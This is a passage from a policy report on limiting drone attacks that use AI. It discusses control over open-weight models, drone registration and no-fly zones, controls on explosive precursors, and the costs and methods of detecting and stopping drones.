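A person can run an open-weight model without an account, so the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train it further to remove those refusals. The licence is the only remaining control, and to enforce it the developer would have to discover a violation and find a court with jurisdiction over the user.

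Meta's experience shows that a licence can do little to prevent military use of an open-weight model. The terms for its Llama models prohibited such use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at a Chinese army institute, had adapted an early version for military intelligence. Meta called this unauthorised but could do nothing more about it. Within days, it exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from the ban.

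Russia has done the same on a larger scale. Bondar reports that it uses Western models, including Llama and those of the French company Mistral, and Chinese ones, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Russian developers build applications on them for government administration and military use, in line with a national strategy of applying foreign models to defence, security and industrial automation. This saves Russia the cost of developing large models from scratch, which it would struggle to do with its limited computing power. But these are mainly language models, and there is no public evidence that they select targets on board Russian drones.

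### Should developers stop releasing open models?

The argument for restricting the release of downloadable vision models is that a release cannot be undone. If a company discovers that attackers are misusing a model on its servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model the same day, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Developers could delay the release of a new model until outside experts had tested how much it would help someone build a weapon, or offer the most capable versions only through their servers. A delay would also give defenders time to prepare. It would slow armed groups and lone attackers most, because they cannot train a comparable model themselves.

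The main objection to restricting new models is that people already have the models they would need. The drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently used small models trained to recognize particular objects, and developers have published the basic tools for training such models for about a decade. Restrictions would not affect those tools. They would also need to apply in both China and the West, since Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models.

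The dangerous abilities of a vision model are also hard to remove. Developers of language models can leave texts about making biological weapons out of the training data, because most users never need them. But a rescue drone needs to recognise people and vehicles just as much as a weapon does, so a model without that ability would be useless for both.

Restrictions would most hurt people who need a model to work offline. A search team in a mountain valley may have no phone signal, and drones that inspect power lines or look for diseased crops often fly where the connection is poor. Blind people use phone apps that describe their surroundings, and with a model on the phone they don't have to send pictures of their home to a company. Small open models also help researchers in poorer countries and let outsiders examine a model's mistakes. Ukrainian air defences benefit too, since some interceptor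 drones use image recognition to hit Russian drones.

The case against restricting small general vision models is stronger, because their benefits are large, they are already widely available, and most of the work of turning one into a reliable weapon comes after the download. Governments would do better to protect the results of that work, since a group would gain far more from a tested targeting program than from another general model. Ukraine lets only vetted companies train on its labelled combat images, and many countries already treat software designed for weapons as a military export. The case against restriction could weaken if a future small model could do the job of a targeting program without special training, which is a reason to test new models before releasing them.

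The United States has so far not restricted the open release of AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the parameters of the most advanced models, but exempted parameters that developers had published. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May.

### Registration, remote identification and flight limits

Most rich countries require drone owners to register, usually if the drone weighs 250 grams or more. Registration gives police the registered owner's name if they recover a drone, and it reminds careless owners that they are responsible for it. Remote identification goes further by requiring a drone to broadcast identifying information while it flies. In the United States, the signal includes the drone's identity and position and the location of its operator or take-off point. Full enforcement there began in March 2024.

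Drone registration and remote identification systems were designed for air safety. They help officials at an airport or stadium distinguish lawful drones from suspicious ones, and they make it easier to find a careless pilot. Someone planning a murder is unlikely to register the drone, and a home-built one may not transmit anything. Still, a drone that does not identify itself near a crowd gives the police an immediate reason to act.

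Manufacturers can also program drones not to take off near airports or enter other restricted areas. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's camera drones, added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones in 2017, while Islamic State was attacking with converted drones. The group lost Mosul that July, so it is hard to tell how much the change contributed to the decline in its attacks. In 2022 DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine, but traders and volunteers continued to supply its drones to both armies.

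In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its automatic no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that enforcement was the authorities' job. The old system had sometimes kept firefighters and police from flying drones in emergencies until they got permission. Flight limits help prevent accidents and impulsive misuse, which are much more common than attacks, but they do nothing to stop a state from using its own military drones and little to stop groups that can build or modify drones themselves.

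### Controls on explosives

Better software does not weaken controls on explosives, which gives them an advantage over measures aimed at AI.

The EU has the most developed system for controlling precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Since February 2021, its rules have banned shops from selling the most dangerous ones above certain concentrations to members of the public without a licence. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Farmers and businesses can still buy what they need but may have to explain what it is for. The United States has focused more on security at chemical plants, but Congress let the main programme for that lapse in July 2023.

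An attacker who has to try several suppliers or give a false explanation is more likely to attract attention, but that only helps if the police respond. Before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, customs officers had passed his name to the security service because he had made a small purchase from a chemical supplier abroad. His name was one of a few dozen, and the service did not follow it up in time.

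Armed groups in a war depend much less on shops for explosives. They capture grenades and shells from armies, take explosives from mines and quarries, or receive them from foreign governments. Better guards and records at military depots would limit their supply more than retail controls would. Such measures hardly affect states, which make their own explosives.

### Detecting and stopping drones

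Defenders have to detect a drone before they can stop it, and many commercial detectors work by picking up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. These detectors are fairly cheap and can sometimes locate the pilot, which lets the police make an arrest. They can't detect a drone that transmits nothing, and such a drone may have no pilot nearby to arrest. Defenders then need radar, cameras or microphones, but small drones can be hard to tell from birds with these sensors and can be lost behind buildings.

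Ukraine has shown that such detection can be cheap. Its network of nearly 10,000 microphones listens for the engines of long-range drones such as the Shahed and calculates their course. American commanders put the price of each sensor at $400 to $500, so the network would cost $4 million to $5 million, about as much as one Patriot air-defence missile. However, small electric drones are much quieter than a Shahed, so sensors must be closer to them to detect them.

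Jamming has been the cheapest way to stop FPV drones, but drones without a radio link, such as some V2Us, have "no signal to jam", as Bondar puts it. Jamming satellite navigation can still mislead drones that rely on it, but some Russian drones navigate by the terrain below them. A country's jammers may therefore still work against most insurgents but fail against a neighbouring army.

The alternatives physically destroy or block the drone. Their costs differ enormously:

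| Defence | Approximate cost per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $400 FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | about one-twelfth | 7.5 times as much |
| Laser, electricity only | $13 | almost nothing | about one-thirtieth |

The average cost of destroying a drone is the cost per shot divided by the chance of success. A $3,000 interceptor that succeeds 95% of the time costs about $3,200 per drone destroyed, and one that succeeds half the time costs $6,000. Both are good value against a Shahed but expensive against an FPV drone. It may still be worth spending $6,000 to stop an FPV drone if that saves a tank or a hospital.

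The laser figure excludes the weapon itself, which costs millions and works poorly in fog or rain. High-power microwave weapons, which damage a drone's electronics, may be better against groups. In an American demonstration in August 2025, one such weapon disabled 49 small drones at once. Microwave weapons work equally well whether or not a drone has a pilot, but their range is short and the beam can damage other electronics.

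Even a good defence can fail against many drones. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Raising the success rate to 99% reduces that to about 18%. It therefore helps to combine several defences that fail for different reasons.

Nets are among the cheapest defenses against small drones. Ukraine has hung them over roads near the front, where they catch drones or detonate them. They are practical for protecting a road, a hospital entrance or a power transformer, but not a whole city.

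Protecting crowds in peacetime also raises legal problems. Until recently, only a few federal agencies in the United States could legally disable a drone. A law passed in December 2025 extended that power to trained state and local police, which matters most for ordinary events where no federal team is present. Jamming can also disrupt phones and emergency radios, and a drone shot down may fall on people. Many of the drones police encounter will belong to careless hobbyists, so officers also need to tell a nuisance from an attack, often within a few seconds.
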